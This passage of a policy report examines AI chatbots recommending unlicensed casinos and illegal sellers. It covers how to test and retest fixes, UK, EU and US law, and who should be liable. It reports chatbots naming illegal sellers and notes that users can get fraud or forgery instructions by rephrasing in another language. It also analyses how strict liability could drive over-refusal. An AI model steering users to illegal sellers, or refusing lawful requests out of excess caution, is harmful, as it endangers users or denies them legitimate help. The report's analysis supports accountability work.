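| They appear only with search switched on | The filter lets their pages through | Check sellers against the official register |
| The text is fine but the links below it are not | Another component adds links without checks | Apply the same check to every link |
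| The reply follows the written policy | The policy allows something it shouldn't | Rewrite the rule, then update the training and grading |

After the correction, testers should use new wordings and other languages, ideally chosen by people who haven't seen the fix. They should also include lawful requests to check whether the correction causes over-refusal. The number of questions they need depends on how common the failure was. By the sample-size formula for uplift trials, about 12 questions before the correction and 12 after could detect a fall in the failure rate from 75 to 25 per cent. Detecting a fall from 5 to 1 per cent would take about 280 each time.

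The developer should then publish the failure rates before and after the correction, the date it was made, and the countries and languages tested. It can leave out the sellers' names and the wordings that worked best. This would let other developers check their own products for the same fault, and let outsiders see whether it came back after a later update.

### Why blocking the reported question is not enough

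Suppose 10,000 people in one country ask a chatbot to recommend a casino each month, in many different wordings, and half of them get the name of an unlicensed one. A newspaper publishes one of these wordings, which accounts for 2 per cent of the questions. Blocking that wording would prevent about 100 bad answers a month and leave about 4,900.

Blocking the casinos named in the article would help more at first, but the chatbot would probably start naming other casinos recommended on the promotional pages it drew on. Checking each seller against the regulator's register works however the user words the question.

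A narrow block also makes later tests misleading. Anyone who repeats the newspaper's question will get a safe answer and may conclude that the developer has solved the problem. The same can happen with instructions for forgery or fraud, which a user may still get by asking in another language.

### What followed the casino findings

After the March 2026 investigation found seven chatbots recommending unlicensed casinos, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI announced a correction or new test results in the statements that Peigné and Portocarrero quote.

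The findings also appear in a public incident database, where the OECD's *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards* classifies the case as an incident, meaning harm has already occurred, and calls that harm "realized and ongoing". An AI system wrote this assessment, which goes further than the evidence because the reporters recorded chatbots' answers, not losses by real gamblers.

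Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the March tests with the same questions. The closest is the Dutch study, which the firm XY Legal Solutions carried out in August and September 2026. According to Evans, it covered ten assistants, including all seven from the March investigation, and some of the questions were neutral. Tupikova reports that each assistant received nine questions and named a casino without a Dutch licence at least once.

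This shows that the problem persisted, but not whether it had become less common. If each assistant had failed independently on 30 per cent of questions, there would still be a 66 per cent chance of all ten failing at least once. The result is therefore compatible with a large improvement since March, or with none. The study's publisher is a quality mark for gambling affiliates, which are websites that earn money by referring customers to casinos. Its members compete with chatbots for those customers, so a repeat of the study by a regulator or university would be more convincing.

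Britain's online safety minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament in April that chatbots covered by the Online Safety Act must protect all users from illegal content, and that the government would go further if the evidence supported it. *Gambling* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes his reply. The site's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page shows that he gave much the same answer in June. He added then that the government would consider examples of chatbots promoting illegal sites to children, although the question had asked about all consumers.

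Murray also pointed to the Illegal Gambling Taskforce. The *Illegal Gambling Taskforce terms of reference*, from Britain's culture department (DCMS), gives it 12 months and requires at least two meetings a year. Its members include technology platforms, payment providers and regulators, but the government will not publish the members' names, so it is hard to tell whether the companies whose chatbots failed are taking part.

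### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services according to what they let users do. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), by the online safety regulator Ofcom, explains that the Act applies to a chatbot if users can share content with each other through it, it searches more than one website or database, or it can generate pornography. The Act does not apply to other chatbots.

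Two chatbots could therefore give the same dangerous answer, but only one would fall under the Act. Ofcom faced this problem when people used Grok to make sexualised images. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, says Ofcom continued to investigate the social network X but decided in February 2026 not to investigate xAI, which provides the standalone Grok app.

Most of the chatbots in the casino tests probably fall under the Act already because they offer live search. However, *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor, identifies two uncertainties. A developer that buys its search results from another company may not control the search engine enough to count as its provider. The Act also defines illegal content in terms of criminal offences, many of which require intent, but does not explain whose intent counts when a chatbot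 writes the text.

The Gambling Commission states that supplying gambling to consumers in Great Britain without a licence is illegal wherever the operator is based, and that advertising unlicensed gambling is also an offence unless the advertiser has a valid defence. But a chatbot that recommends an unlicensed casino without payment may not be advertising it in the legal sense.

The Act's strongest duties concern a list of priority offences. When Parliament passed the Act, the list included fraud and the supply of controlled drugs but not advertising unlawful gambling. The law firm CMS suggests in *High stakes, higher standards* that promoting unlicensed gambling could still be an illegal harm that gambling operators have to assess.

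A search service has to limit illegal content outside the priority list only if it knows about that content. A detailed complaint could give a developer that knowledge and so create a duty to act, which is another reason to record when each report arrived and what staff did about it.

### What the December 2026 consultation proposes

On 8 December 2026 the British government opened a consultation on extending the Act to chatbots it does not cover. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking only how to close this gap. They propose a new category of AI services that Ofcom would oversee.

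DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act for a user. Each provider would have to assess how likely its service is to generate illegal content, then reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine a provider that failed to do this up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) mentions targeted exemptions, which could spare low-risk services some of this work.

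Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the government the power to make these changes. The power covers illegal content that AI generates and the use of AI services to commit or "facilitate" priority offences. A chatbot that helped someone find a drug dealer might be covered under facilitation even if the text of its answer was legal.

The same section lets ministers amend any part of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot, and they could use this power to settle the question of intent. They can also extend the Act's duties on fraudulent adverts to AI services and apply the new rules to providers abroad that have links with the UK.

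The proposal may affect casino recommendations less than it appears to. The Act probably covers chatbots with live search already, and the harms ministers have listed include fraud but not unlicensed gambling. Stating clearly that recommending an unlicensed casino is illegal content, or adding unlicensed gambling to the priority list, would do more than extending the Act to more chatbots.

Lawyers have criticised the approach for opposite reasons. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects chatbots to need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he already considers too prescriptive. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* warns that the new power does not cover answers that are dangerous but legal. These could include a detailed reply about taking a drug.

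In March 2026, the House of Lords approved amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* by the law firm RPC. The government preferred regulation.

The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Until then, Ofcom can act only against chatbots that the existing Act covers.

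### How EU law could apply

The EU's Digital Services Act defines illegal content broadly, including information about selling a product or providing a service in breach of EU law or a member state's law. Recommending a casino without a national licence could therefore qualify more easily than under the British Act.

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, and pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in 2023, so the AI answers in those search engines are the easiest for it to regulate.

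A chatbot with live search could also count as a search engine, because the law allows for results "in any format". One that answers only from its training data fits the definition poorly. The Act's protection for companies that store other people's content is unlikely to help a developer whose own model wrote the recommendation.

The EU's AI Act regulates models as well as services. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act's code of practice concentrates on large-scale dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is poorly suited to a chatbot that lists casinos. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. A regulator might try to apply this ban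 to gambling addiction, but the developer could reply that the user had asked for the casino.

Tiemo Wölken, a German member of the European Parliament who helped shape the Digital Services Act, told Peigné and Portocarrero that the EU could make better use of both laws. A Commission official told them in March that it was monitoring how chatbots engage with users, was in contact with national authorities and would assess whether to follow up. The Commission does not appear to have announced any action on the casino findings since. National gambling regulators can still act under their own laws, but an order against a casino doesn't change what the chatbot recommends.

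### US law and the courts

No single US law sets out what a chatbot developer must do about illegal sellers. One of the most relevant state laws, in Texas, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage a person to commit a crime. Prem and Kshirsagar applied this law to the chatbots that linked to markets for betting on the Texas Senate race, and found that the crucial question is what counts as intent.

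A developer could argue that it never aimed to encourage illegal betting and that the link came from a search. That defence is weaker once someone has reported the problem, because leaving a known fault in place starts to look deliberate. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days after a warning to correct a violation. That deadline is much easier to meet if the developer can already reproduce a failure, fix it and retest.

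A 2025 California law bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense in civil cases that the system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the chatbot's answer caused a loss.

Federal action has focused on other problems. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which makes it less certain how long some state rules will last.

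Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most claims over information that somebody else provided. It probably protects a search engine that links to an illegal pharmacy. A chatbot writes its own recommendations, so the same protection may not apply to them. A developer could still claim it for a passage the chatbot quotes from a website, so one reply could contain both protected and unprotected text.

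Court decisions on what chatbots say give only partial guidance. The parties in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suicide case, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide the product liability claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Such a warning might help a chatbot company less in a pharmacy case, where a seller who looked genuine could hurt a patient.

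### Who should answer for a recommendation

Making only the seller liable would leave many customers with nobody to sue, even though the seller is obviously to blame for breaking the licensing law and taking the money. Many illegal casinos operate from places where European regulators have little power, and a rogue pharmacy can close its website and open another.

Users bear some responsibility when they knowingly ask for an illegal seller. The argument for holding them responsible is much weaker when they ask a neutral question, because they may not know that the casino a chatbot recommends lacks a licence. It is also weak for people who have joined self-exclusion schemes, since they join because they expect to want to gamble again.

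A search supplier may have ranked the illegal seller's page highly, and it can remove the page for every chatbot that uses its results. The chatbot's answer comes from the developer's software, which can check each name against a register before showing the answer to the user. The two companies can agree by contract to share the cost of a claim, but the user shouldn't have to work out which company's software failed.

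Campaigners mostly want to hold technology companies responsible. Will Prochaska of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads wants a law requiring platforms to verify any gambling operator before promoting it. *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling*, from the British Christian charity CARE, quotes Chloe Long, whose brother Ollie took his own life in 2024. Illegal casinos were one factor in his death, and she wants social media and AI platforms held accountable if they drive people to such sites. CARE does not suggest that a chatbot played any part in his death.

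Businesses that put a chatbot on their website can also be liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An online pharmacy that used a general-purpose model would have little excuse if the chatbot gave a wrong answer about the pharmacy's licence.

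### Would strict liability cause over-refusal?

Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for the harm from an illegal recommendation even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Victims would not need to prove carelessness, which is hard to do when the company holds the evidence. The main objection is that developers would protect themselves by refusing to name any seller.

A simple calculation shows when that would happen. If b is what the developer gains from an answer, p the chance that the seller is illegal and D the average payment for each illegal recommendation, then naming the seller is worthwhile only if:

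b > p × D

Suppose an answer is worth one cent to the developer and the law imposes a fixed penalty of $1,000 for every illegal recommendation. The developer would name a pharmacy only if the chance of a mistake was below 1 in 100,000. If its register check was wrong once in 10,000 times, it would name no pharmacies at all, even though it would have given 9,999 of every 10,000 patients the name of a lawful one.

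If the developer had to pay only for losses users could prove, far fewer mistakes would lead to a payment. If one in every 100 illegal recommendations led to a successful $1,000 claim, D would fall to $10, and the same register check would be accurate enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that the risk of over-refusal depends on how the law calculates payments as well as whether liability is strict.

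The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of carelessness. The injured person must still show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not money lost at a casino, so it would help someone poisoned by a fake medicine more than a gambler.

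Alternatively, the law could make developers liable only if they fail to take reasonable care. A court could ask whether the developer checked the register, acted on reports and retested its corrections. This would reward a developer for building a good check, whereas a fixed penalty might lead it to stop its chatbot from discussing the subject. The law would also need to require developers to keep records of their checks and let claimants see them. Otherwise, a patient harmed by a rogue pharmacy would have to prove the developer's failure without access to the evidence.
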